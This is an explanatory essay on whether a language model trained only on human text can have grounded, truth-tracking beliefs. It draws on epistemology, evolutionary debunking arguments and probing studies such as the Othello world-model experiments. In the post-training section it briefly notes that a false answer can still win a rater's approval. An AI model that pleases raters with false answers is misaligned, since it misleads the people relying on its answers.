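# Can a system trained only on human text have grounded, truth-tracking beliefs?

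## What is being asked, and how a model learns from text

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a piece of text continues by training on a very large body of writing. People use these programs to answer questions, write code and look up facts. A *text-only model* is trained on and given only written text, so it has never seen, touched or measured anything. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a model can have beliefs about the world, and about how far anyone should trust those beliefs if it does.

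Water boils at a lower temperature in La Paz, Bolivia, than at sea level. Somebody with a thermometer had to find out that altitude matters. In the late eighteenth century, the Genevan naturalist Horace-Bénédict de Saussure carried a spirit lamp up Mont Blanc, and Figuier, in an 1870 book, gives his reading for boiling water there as 85 °C. Charles Darwin encountered the same effect in the Andes. The Irish Times' *Darwin's spuds wouldn't cook in the Andes* quotes his account of potatoes that stayed hard after a night on the fire. His companions blamed the new pot, but Darwin correctly blamed the thin air. A liquid boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the air above it, so it boils at a lower temperature under thinner air.

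Then many people wrote it down. Davidson (2014), in the *Oxford Companion to Food*, gives the boiling point of water in La Paz as around 87 °C, with a rule of thumb that it falls by a third of a degree for every 100 metres of height. The US Department of Agriculture's *High Altitude Cooking* gives a drop of just under 1 °F per 500 feet, which leads to nearly the same figure for La Paz.

The written record also contains many errors. In 2011 an expedition measured the temperature of boiling water on its way into the Bolivian Andes and invited schools to send in readings. On impossible2possible's *Boiling Water* page, a school at 614 feet reports 106 °C and one at 669 feet reports 99 °C. Even the textbook sentence is inexact. Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, boiled water in different vessels at normal pressure and got temperatures up to 3 °C apart; with the dissolved air removed,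 the water reached 108 or 109 °C before it exploded. The La Paz comparison still holds if one uses the same pot and the same water in both places. Many people also don't know about the effect of altitude. In the survey behind Pew Research Center's *Does water's boiling point change with altitude?*, only 34% of Americans knew that water boils at a lower temperature in Denver than in Los Angeles.

A developer trains a model on all these kinds of writing. When a user asks about La Paz, the model gives the right answer and the explanation about air pressure, though it has never had any direct contact with water.

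### Pretraining and post-training

Before training starts, the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, have random values. Software cuts the training text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly, so that the token that did come next would get a higher probability. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity that this procedure pushes up as

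L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is a token, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the weights. Nobody has to label the data, because the text supplies its own right answers, and there can be trillions of them.

Suppose the stretch is "In La Paz, water boils at a" and the next word in the text is "lower". With invented but realistic numbers, one small step of training might look like this:

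| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| lower | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| higher | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| different | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| all others | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The penalty for this token, the negative logarithm of its probability, falls from about 0.92 to 0.87. The rule contains nothing about water, and if the writer had put "higher", the same step would have raised the probability of "higher". Yet the same weights also have to predict cookery books, physics lessons and mountaineers' diaries, and van Duijn and colleagues describe the result as a rich representation of language, of relations between concepts and of "world knowledge". The dispute is over whether "world knowledge" is an accurate description.

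A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers change this through *post-training*. They first train the model on example answers. They then collect people's judgments of which answers are better, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use its scores to adjust the first. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can replace the human judgments, giving +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. These signals reward different things, since a false answer can still please a rater. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a philosophical paper on how errors in a model's output get caught, warns against treating a rater's approval as if it were feedback about truth. The model almost certainly learns the La Paz fact during pretraining, but according to van Duijn and colleagues, how much of a model's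 knowledge comes from pretraining in general is still an open question.

### Belief, justification and knowledge

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case (*Belief*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). A belief need not be important, and we need not be thinking about it. For example, most people in a room with a coffee mug on the desk believe that there is a mug on the desk. Philosophers disagree about what believing consists in. On representational views, the believer has a stored representation with the right content, and it plays the right part in reasoning and action. On dispositional views, believing is a pattern of actual and possible behaviour, such as assenting to the claim, relying on it in plans and being surprised when it turns out to be false. It is convenient to speak of a model's "beliefs" before settling whether it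 meets either standard.

*Justification* separates a proper belief from a lucky one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and is certain, for no reason, that it will land tails. When it does, his belief turns out to be true, but he did not know it. Philosophers disagree about what would have justified his belief. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on states inside the believer, such as the evidence she has. Externalists let outside facts count. Process reliabilists, who are externalists, ask whether the way she formed the belief usually produces true beliefs. The choice matters for a text-only model because it is fairly easy to count how often such a system is right, but hard to say what its evidence is.

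Someone can also have good reasons for a belief but hold it for other reasons. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it because a black cat crossed the street. Similarly, a model's training corpus may contain de Saussure's reading and a sound explanation of it, but the model's answer may depend more on a stock phrase that thousands of websites copied from each other.

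The traditional analysis defines *knowledge* as justified true belief. Most philosophers now think this is too weak, largely because of cases that Edmund Gettier published in 1963. In a later case of the same kind, James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot that looks exactly like a dog, but a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck. No revision of the analysis has won general acceptance.

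That makes "does the model *know* it?" a poor research question. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) worked out how five philosophical definitions of knowledge would apply to language models and surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists. The two groups preferred different definitions, and respondents disagreed about when a model can be said to know something. In much of the technical literature, a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence like "The capital of Germany is __". But a model can pass that test with "Berlin" and then complete a reworded version with "Hamburg".

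### Aboutness, justification, tracking

It helps to ask three narrower questions in place of the big one.

The question of *aboutness* is whether anything inside the model is about La Paz, water and temperature, or only about the words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, to believe that the earth moves, for example, is to have a belief about the earth, and that belief is true only if the earth does move. *Referential grounding* is the relation that connects an internal state to a thing in the world and not just to other words.

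*Justification*: supposing the state is about La Paz, does the model hold it in a way that makes it proper to believe?

A belief *tracks* the truth if it varies with the facts. One exact version of this is *sensitivity*, which requires that the believer would not hold the belief if it were false. For example, the model's belief that water boils at 87 °C in La Paz is sensitive if the model would not have answered 87 if water there boiled at 100 °C.

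A belief can be about something without being justified. William's belief is clearly about a particular coin, but nothing justifies it. Reynolds gives an example closer to language models, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may produce it using a calibrated instrument with a log and reference standards. A text-only model may produce the same sentence because such numbers are typical of that kind of text. In both cases the sentence is about the same lead and is true under the same conditions, but only the laboratory has evidence for it.

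Justification without tracking is just as common. A woman in La Paz reads a printed timetable from a careful bus company and believes that her bus leaves at 8.10, but the company changed the departure time this morning. Her belief was justified, but it didn't track the truth, because she would have held it whatever the company had decided. A text-only model is in the same position with everything that happened after its training text was collected. Its belief about the boiling point of water in La Paz should stay true, because the city's altitude won't change, but its belief about who is mayor may become false.

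Tracking can also occur in organisms to which the idea of justification doesn't apply. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that reliably line up with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who uses this example in his account of representation, denies that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs.

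The La Paz claim shows that tracking has two parts, *inherited correction* and *live correction*. If the city were at sea level, people there would have measured and written down a different figure, and the model would have learned that one. The fact reaches the model through the people who checked it, and the errors they fixed before writing count as inherited correction. Live correction requires a working way to find and fix new errors after training. A text-only model can have a lot of inherited correction without any live correction.

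### How close real systems come to text alone

Most leading models of 2026 take images as well as words, and their developers train them against automatic checkers, so they are not text-only. Van Duijn and colleagues use "language model" broadly, to include systems that process pictures, computer code and commands to other software. They also describe the *harness*, the program around the model that lets it call tools and act on the results. If someone asks a current assistant about La Paz, the answer may come from a web page it has just fetched. The closest thing to a text-only model is the historical-text model, which researchers train from scratch on nothing written after a chosen date, such as 1913 or 1931.

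Reynolds therefore treats the text-only model as a limiting case, a baseline that shows what each addition contributes. These additions help with only some tasks. By his account, image input should make a system better at recognising objects but do little for calibrated measurement, and a model that learned arithmetic against a checker still cannot determine whether today's figure is right. Training probably included no camera or checker observing a kettle in La Paz, so that fact still reaches the model through human writing, as does a very large share of what even the newest systems produce about the world.

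### The sceptical and the optimistic answer

The sceptic's first point is that the model receives only the form of language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment in 2020, which Reynolds summarises, about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns to predict their messages so well that it tries to pass for one of them. But it has never observed either island, so its messages have no connection with what the two people are talking about. The sceptic adds that pretraining never rewards truth as such. It raised the probability of "lower" because a writer wrote "lower". Hicks and colleagues concluded in 2024 that systems like ChatGPT produce text without regard for its truth, which is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt meant by "bullshit". On this view, the model is right about La Paz only because the writers were, and it would have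 repeated the cursed-pot theory just as fluently.

The optimist replies that almost everyone who believes the La Paz claim read it or heard it, and we readily say that they know it even though they have never taken a thermometer there. Words already refer because of the history of people using them, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer through that same history. David Chalmers adds that thought may not need senses at all. People measured, argued and corrected one another before and while they wrote the text, so it is not an arbitrary string of symbols, and a system that predicts it well enough has to pick up some of the structure that shaped it. A model trained only on moves from the board game Othello formed an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered that record, its predicted moves changed. If water shaped the measurements, the measurements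 shaped the texts and the texts shaped the weights, then water indirectly influenced the model's answer.

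## Human perception and reasoning as the source of the text

De Saussure's figure for the temperature of boiling water on Mont Blanc depends on his eyesight and memory. If he misread the thermometer, every book that repeats the figure is wrong, and a model trained on those books can't measure the temperature itself. Almost everything a text-only model could get right about the physical world has the same weakness, because somebody first had to perceive it or work it out from what others perceived.

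*Evolutionary debunking arguments* challenge the common assumption that people are fairly good at forming true beliefs. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped our minds for survival and reproduction, which gives us little or no reason to expect our beliefs to be true.

### Why selection should favour accurate perception

The usual argument for trusting our senses is that mistakes are dangerous. An animal that misjudges the distance to a ledge may fall off it. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who mistakes a tiger for a bunny. Animals that make fewer such mistakes leave more offspring, who inherit their eyes and brains. Natural selection should improve reasoning in the same way. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann,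 2023) quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that creatures "inveterately wrong in their inductions" tend to die before they reproduce.

The evolutionary argument supports accuracy only where errors are harmful, and some errors are useful. A contributor to the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as being 20 feet away, and survives more often as a result. Perception that once worked well can also fail when the surroundings change. Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* describes a male Australian jewel beetle that tries to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, presumably because the glass looks like a female's shiny wing cases. Reading a thermometer is also a new task in evolutionary terms, so the examples of the ledge and the tiger do not settle whether people do it well.

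### Plantinga's argument

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga aims his argument at people who accept both evolution and naturalism, which he treats as roughly the claim that there is no God. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, set out the argument in steps, using E for evolution, N for naturalism, and R for the claim that our faculties are reliable, so that the great bulk of our beliefs are true.

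1. The probability of R, given E and N, is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. So anyone who believes E and N has a *defeater* for R, a reason that removes her justification for believing it.
3. Anyone who should stop believing R should stop believing everything else, since all her beliefs come from the same faculties.
4. That includes E and N, so the combination defeats itself.

Plantinga defends the first step by considering how beliefs might relate to behaviour. They might have no connection with it, in which case selection cannot improve them. They might be by-products of the brain events that cause behaviour. They might cause behaviour only through their physical form, as a loud word can wake a baby whatever it means. Even if the content of our beliefs does guide what we do, Plantinga argues, false beliefs can guide it just as well. He imagines Paul, a prehistoric man who wants a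 tiger to eat him but whose false beliefs keep him out of its reach.

Fitelson and Sober answer that selection can only act on variants that arise. A machine gun would protect a zebra from lions, but no zebra ever had one, and we have no reason to think that any of our ancestors had Paul's elaborate set of compensating errors. The by-product idea doesn't help Plantinga much either. Malaria resistance and anaemia are correlated in some populations because the same gene causes both, though neither causes the other. True belief and useful behaviour could be correlated in the same way. Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, goes further, arguing that selection can favour true beliefs even when their content causes nothing, if that content is conceptually tied to the behaviour that goes with it.

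Fitelson and Sober also point out that evidence can be informative even if it adds nothing once you know some other fact. A low barometer reading is a good guide to rain, although it adds nothing if you already know that a storm is coming. Similarly, true beliefs may be more likely to evolve because they may lead to useful behaviour more often, even though selection doesn't favour them over false beliefs that lead to equally useful behaviour.

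The inference from the probability of R to a defeater for R is also weak. Few people could put a number on the probability of special relativity given that birds fly, but nobody thinks physicists should therefore give up relativity. A naturalist may have other grounds for believing R. Even if she stops believing that the great bulk of her beliefs are true, she can still hold that at least half of them are. In his reply, *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) concedes an error in a separate, preliminary argument but maintains that the main one is unaffected.

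These objections leave Plantinga's conclusion unsupported, but they don't prove that our faculties are reliable. Fitelson and Sober accept that nobody, theist or naturalist, can prove that to a sceptic who doubts every observation and every rule of inference at once. They also find a weaker worry reasonable, that evolution could well have made people good at practical matters but worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science, and they think the sensible response is humility.

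### Street's dilemma about values

Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma" (2006) concerns only evaluative beliefs, such as the belief that we ought to look after our children. She argues against realism about value, the view that such claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has clearly influenced what people value, since parents who cared for their children left more descendants. Street asks the realist whether that influence is connected to the independent truths. If it isn't, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to have ended up anywhere near them.

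A realist might say that evolution connects our values to the truth, because ancestors who grasped the truth about value survived better. Street replies that this is a poor scientific explanation, since people who value their children feed them whether or not there is any independent truth about the children's value. Some realists answer that survival is, on the whole, good, so selection for survival pushed us towards some true values. But this answer relies on the belief that survival is good, which is an evaluative belief of just the kind in question.

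Street concludes that realism about value is false, but she doesn't ask people to give up values such as love for their children. Her dilemma also doesn't extend easily to perception, because we have to mention the ledge to explain why animals that believed it was there outlived those that didn't. Levinstein and Herrmann cite Street among those who hold that the usefulness of accurate beliefs puts selective pressure on organisms.

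### Fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks that we don't see even a ledge as it really is. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash's *The interface theory of perception* compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon helps us use the file, but the file itself doesn't have the icon's colour or position. On this view, space, time and physical objects are icons too. The obvious objection is that people who ignore cliffs die. The view, as stated in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), accepts this and holds that we should take our perceptions seriously, and so avoid cliffs and snakes, without taking them literally.

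The theory owes much of its influence to simulations. Martínez rebuilds the main model with bananas, whose colour runs from 0 (green) through yellow to 1 (black). The animal has only four percepts and picks the banana that produces the highest-ranked one. Hoffman's group counts a perceptual strategy as *veridical*, or truthful, if a higher percept always means a higher position on the colour scale. The best strategy would be veridical if nutrition rose steadily along the scale, but bananas are most nutritious in the middle. With this bell-shaped payoff, the best veridical strategy earns 0.48 on average, because it lumps black bananas together with yellow ones. An "interface" strategy, which gives equally nutritious green and black bananas the same percept, earns 0.67. When Hoffman and his colleagues let such strategies compete and reproduce over many generations, the veridical ones died out.

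Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned this into a theorem. Their worked example has three foods and two sensations, x₁ and x₂. From the priors and likelihoods that they supply, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Food | Fitness value | Probability given x₁ | Probability given x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
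| C | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

A "Truth" animal takes each sensation to indicate its most probable food. It believes that x₁ is B and x₂ is C, and it prefers B, so it chooses x₁, for an average payoff of (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5. A "Fitness-only" animal compares the average payoffs directly and chooses x₂, which is worth (60 + 12 + 27)/15 = 6.6. According to the theorem, for an animal with n possible percepts and arbitrarily chosen payoffs and prior probabilities, the Fitness-only strategy strictly dominates the Truth strategy with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This lower bound is a third for four percepts and about 98% for a hundred.

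The name "Fitness-only" is misleading, because the animal has to use the probability of every food to get 6.6. It therefore relies on more information about the world than its rival, which throws away everything except its best guess. The example shows that an animal shouldn't rely on a best guess alone when an unlikely outcome is worth a great deal, not that it can do without information about the world. Prakash and colleagues reply that they adopted the framework of inference about the world only so that the two strategies could compete, and that they reject it as an account of perception. But if they reject it, the theorem gives their own account little support.

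Jonathan Cohen raised a different objection, that the winning animals do perceive payoffs accurately. Hoffman's side answered in a summary on Leiter Reports that payoffs are not objective features of the world, since they disappear if the organism does.

### Perception that serves many goals

In Hoffman's simulations the animal has one need and one source of information. Martínez changes this slightly by adding a second source. Some bark beetles choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark, and neither is enough alone. In his model a weak smell is best when the bark is dark and a strong smell is best when it is light. The two kinds of tree are equally common, and the beetle can see the colour. An interface strategy that suits only one kind of tree scores 0.40, and one that is a compromise between them scores 0.44. The truthful strategy, which registers how strong the smell is and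 lets the beetle combine that with the colour, scores 0.66. It wins whenever the payoff curves for dark and light bark peak more than about one standard deviation apart.

Berke and colleagues added more goals. A stick looks the same to us whether we want firewood or a weapon, though we judge it differently. In their simulations, 1,000 agents perceived eleven quantities of a resource using only two colours, red and green. An agent could act differently for each goal, but it had to use the same colour scheme for all of them. Each agent made 100 choices, agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, and each colour in a scheme had a 0.1% chance of mutating. After 1,500 generations with a single goal, a veridical scheme had won in only 8% of runs, much as Hoffman would predict. With five possible goals the figure was 12%, with 200 it was more than half, and with 2,000 it was 97%. Fewer goals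 are needed if they differ enough. With just two goals whose payoff curves barely overlapped, veridical schemes won every time.

In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues find that partly accurate perception does better in Hoffman's model when the environment can change. A Psychonomic Society commentary, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, argues that if the interface theory is true, we could never know it. Hoffman's case also relies partly on what biologists learned about evolution by looking at animals and fossils.

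These results have limits. Berke and colleagues assume that our goals cannot alter what we see, which psychologists dispute, and they allow that the interface theory might suit an animal such as a dung beetle, which may have few goals. "Veridical" is also a weak standard in these models, since an agent that sees small amounts as red and large amounts as green meets it. That standard is still enough for some purposes. The La Paz claim, that water boils at a lower temperature there than at sea level, is about order, so an observer who can tell which of two columns of mercury is higher can establish it.

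### Entitlement from proper function

If selection did favour accurate perception, the philosopher Peter Graham thinks that this history can justify our beliefs. He starts from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and pass on their hearts. Likewise, reliably producing true beliefs can be a function of perception if perceptual systems spread because they did that. When such a system is working normally, the beliefs it produces have *entitlement*, a kind of justification for which the believer needs no argument. Somebody fooled by a good hologram is still entitled to her belief, because her visual system is working normally. Simple process reliabilism bases justification on how often a process gets things right, whereas Graham also considers why the process exists.

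Tyler Burge objects that biological success and accurate representation are different things. Peacocke's prey animal is a biological success partly because it sees the predator in the wrong place. A defender of Graham can reply by returning to the example of the heart. Hearts were selected because they helped animals produce offspring, but their function is to pump blood because that is how they helped. If eyes usually helped by seeing accurately, accuracy can be their function, even if they also produce some useful distortions.

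In principle, it seems that training could play the role of selection here. Martínez notes that on the most common account, functions can come from natural selection, learning or design, and pretraining does preserve internal features that work. But it preserves them because they help predict text, whether or not they are accurate. A feature that links thin air to a lower boiling point helps a model predict physics lessons and mountaineers' diaries, and one that links the brain to the false claim that "we only use ten per cent" helps it predict self-help books. One could argue that the first feature survived because it was accurate and that truth is therefore part of its function, but this argument works only where the writers were mostly right. So pretraining alone does not give a model the kind of entitlement that Graham attributes to perceivers.

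### Training compared with natural selection

Evolution selects for fitness and training selects for accurate prediction, so neither selects for truth directly. It doesn't follow, as sceptics about language models infer, that truth plays no part in how the models work. Levinstein and Herrmann compare an investor who cares only about profit but still needs beliefs about companies, and it helps her if they are true. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024), applies the point to people, who track the truth in some domains as a by-product of a process that maximises genetic fitness. Fitelson and Sober's barometer example applies here too. Training doesn't favour the more truthful of two models that predict equally well, but keeping track of the facts may be one of the better ways to predict. Levinstein and Herrmann add that selection sometimes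 favours misperception, or no beliefs at all, so whether a given model tracks the truth has to be tested by experiment.

The work on multiple goals also seems to apply to language models, because one set of weights has to predict many kinds of writing. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general version of Berke and colleagues' result. If one fixed representation of the world has to serve many tasks, and it has enough capacity, the best one keeps exactly the distinctions those tasks require. This part of the proof holds whether the representation comes from natural selection or from *gradient descent*, the method of small adjustments used in pretraining.

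The first catch is that a language model's internal states change with the surrounding text, even though its weights are fixed after training, so it could in principle represent water one way in a physics lesson and another way in a fairy tale. Berke and colleagues' argument depends on ruling out this kind of switching in people. The second catch is that a model can perform well with inaccurate representations. In some of Dalla Riva's simulations, the populations with the lowest average error had the least accurate representations, because they confused states that the tasks rarely required them to tell apart. Similarly, a language model can lose any distinction that makes no difference to what people write, with little effect on its prediction score.

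The parallel between animals and language models fails because they are penalized for different errors. A goat that misjudges a ledge falls, even if every other goat in the herd made the same mistake. Pretraining penalizes a model only for failing to match the text, so it doesn't penalize an error that the writers share, and it can penalize the model for correcting that error.

Pew's survey, in which 34% of Americans gave the right answer about altitude, shows how expensive. Imagine a corpus in which randomly chosen respondents each write down an answer, with nothing to show who is well informed, and count every wrong answer as the same answer. A model that gives the truth a probability of 0.34 has an average penalty of

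−0.34 ln 0.34 − 0.66 ln 0.66 ≈ 0.64.

A model that assigned the truth a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of about 3.04, and training would push that probability back towards 0.34. The truth is much easier to learn from real corpora, because physicists and cookery writers discuss boiling points more than most people do, and a model can learn to tell from the context who is writing. But it still learns to predict what that kind of writer would say.

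In one respect, pretraining is less biased than natural selection. Selection can favour prey that always see a predator as closer than it is, because fleeing needlessly does less harm than being eaten. The pretraining penalty doesn't favour caution in this way. On average, it is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. So pretraining gives a model no reason to add false alarms, though the model will learn to reproduce those that people write down.

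### What a model inherits

People have already corrected some of their shared errors in the text they write. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we have measured them. A text-only model never sees the lines, and its corpus probably contains many statements that they are equal, because people have measured them and written down the result. Fitelson and Sober mention research by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others, who found that people also use rules of thumb that lead to systematic mistakes. Where psychologists have described such a mistake, a model can read about it. But people also make these mistakes while they write, and a model that predicts their writing well has to predict the mistakes too. Errors that nobody has noticed are worse, because if everyone shares an error, no disagreement in the text will reveal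 it.

A successful argument against the reliability of human faculties would therefore apply to the model as well. If Plantinga were right that naturalists should not trust their own minds, they would have little reason to trust a machine that learned everything from other human minds. Comparing millions of writers would not help, because they would all have the same doubtful faculties. If Hoffman were right, the text would describe our icons, and the model would learn how the icons behave. It might still give correct practical advice, such as when to take potatoes off the fire. Street's dilemma is the most troubling of the three because it is the hardest to answer with an experiment. If selection shaped our values without regard to any independent truth about value, a model that learned its values from us has no better access to that truth than we do, even though the model itself did not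 evolve by natural selection.

A vindication of human perception carries over less well to a model. The best replies to Hoffman depend on the fact that an animal acts on what it perceives, for many different purposes, and suffers when it gets the world wrong. Pretraining lacks these features. The replies give good reasons to trust the people who wrote the text, and a model benefits from having better sources, but they don't show that the model's own way of forming beliefs is reliable. If Berke and colleagues are right, de Saussure could probably see where his thermometer stood, but the model has only what he and others wrote down afterwards.

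## What written text preserves of the world

De Saussure's reading appeared in print as a sentence. Most of what people perceive is never stated in print, but some of it still affects which words they write. A text-only model can therefore learn about the world both from explicit statements of fact and from patterns in what people mention together.

### How a hidden cause affects the words

At high altitude, potatoes cook slowly, visitors get short of breath and the sun burns skin faster. A diary from La Paz is more likely than one from Rotterdam to mention all of this, even if the diarist never mentions the altitude. A program that predicts diaries could learn how often each pair of topics appears together, which for 20 topics means 190 pairs. Or it could estimate one hidden quantity, the altitude, and learn how each topic depends on it. The second approach takes fewer numbers and also works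 for combinations of topics that no diary in the training text contained.

In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained very small networks on an artificial version of this problem. Their "text" consists of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stands for a cause, positive or negative with equal probability. The other two stand for its effects, each matching the cause with probability p. If p is 0.8, the odds that the cause is positive are 4 to 1 after one positive effect. A second positive effect multiplies them by 4 again, to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second effect is negative, the odds return to even.

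The researchers trained 45 networks, with only 4,051 weights each, to predict the next symbol. Each network saw three sets of symbols with different values of p, and for one set the training never included predicting the cause from both effects. The networks were less accurate on these omitted cases than elsewhere, but still far better than a random baseline. When the researchers altered the internal quantity that encoded the state of the cause, the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires. So a network can develop a representation of a hidden cause just by learning to predict symbols, at least when there is only one cause and it always works the same way.

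### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known demonstration uses the game of Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. A transcript of a game lists only the squares played, such as "C4". To work out which moves are legal next, a reader must know the colour of each disc on the board, which the transcript never states.

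Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million transcripts of random legal Othello games. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings.

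They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts the state of each square from the model's internal activity. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also edited the activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and compared the model's resulting predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The model made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions. The edit worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), which could not have appeared in training.

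Later work simplified and extended the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that adding or subtracting a fixed vector is enough to change what it records for a square. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%, and was 22–37% for models trained on the much smaller set of human championship games.

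These experiments show that a system trained only on sequences can learn more than surface statistics. But Othello transcripts have advantages that ordinary writing lacks: every game follows the rules, no transcript contains a lie, and the moves completely determine the state of the board.

### Recovering a map from newspapers

Geography is a harder test because text about places is incomplete, and most of it was not written to describe where they are. The distances below are real, but the counts are invented. They assume a million newspaper paragraphs, of which 2,000 mention Memphis, 2,000 mention Nashville and 10,000 mention Chicago.

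| Pair | Paragraphs expected by chance | Paragraphs found | Ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis–Nashville | 4 | 40 | 10 | 315 km |
| Memphis–Chicago | 20 | 60 | 3 | 775 km |
| Nashville–Chicago | 20 | 80 | 4 | 635 km |

In the raw counts, Memphis appears more often with Chicago than with Nashville, but only because Chicago appears in so many paragraphs. Dividing each count by the number expected by chance ranks the pairs correctly by distance. Suppose this ratio falls by a fixed percentage with every extra kilometre. If we know that Memphis is 315 km from Nashville and 775 km from Chicago, the rate is ln(10/3)/(775 − 315), or about 0.00262 per kilometre. The distance from Nashville to Chicago should be 315 + ln(10/4)/0.00262, or about 665 km, which is 30 km too much. Three distances fix the shape of a triangle, so the counts yield a small map. They don't show which way is north,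 and a mirror image would fit them equally well.

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s to map 50 large American cities. Since two cities may never share a paragraph, their method also compared the words around each city's name. The resulting map correlated with the real one at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. These figures are modest, but when 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, the correlation for their average map was only 0.56. How often a newspaper mentioned a city correlated even more strongly with the city's population, at between 0.61 and 0.85.

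### Maps and dates inside language models

Large models do much better. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed tens of thousands of headlines and names of places, people and artworks to Meta's Llama 2 models. They trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the models' internal activity, and scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. On names the probes had not seen, probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.36 for places within New York City.

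Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the objection that a model might record only which country each place is in, with the probe supplying the geography by learning where each country lies. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. They scored each place by the fraction of all the probe's predictions that fell closer to its true position than the prediction for that place did, so lower is better and a random guess scores 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the score from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position.

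Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, pressed the objection much harder. He repeated the analysis without any network to process the names, using *static vectors*, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words occur near a given word or name.

| What the probe reads | R² for latitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Static vectors of the words in the name | 0.48 | 3,480 km |
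| Static vectors of the place's Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 758 km |

Most of the language models' advantage came from putting places in the right country. Someone who knew only each place's country and guessed that country's average position would score 0.96. Within countries, even Llama 2 ordered places poorly, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude. When Barenholtz left out a continent, every method did worse than guessing the continent's average position. The words that predict location are often trivial. Names of eastern places have vectors close to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western places have vectors close to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

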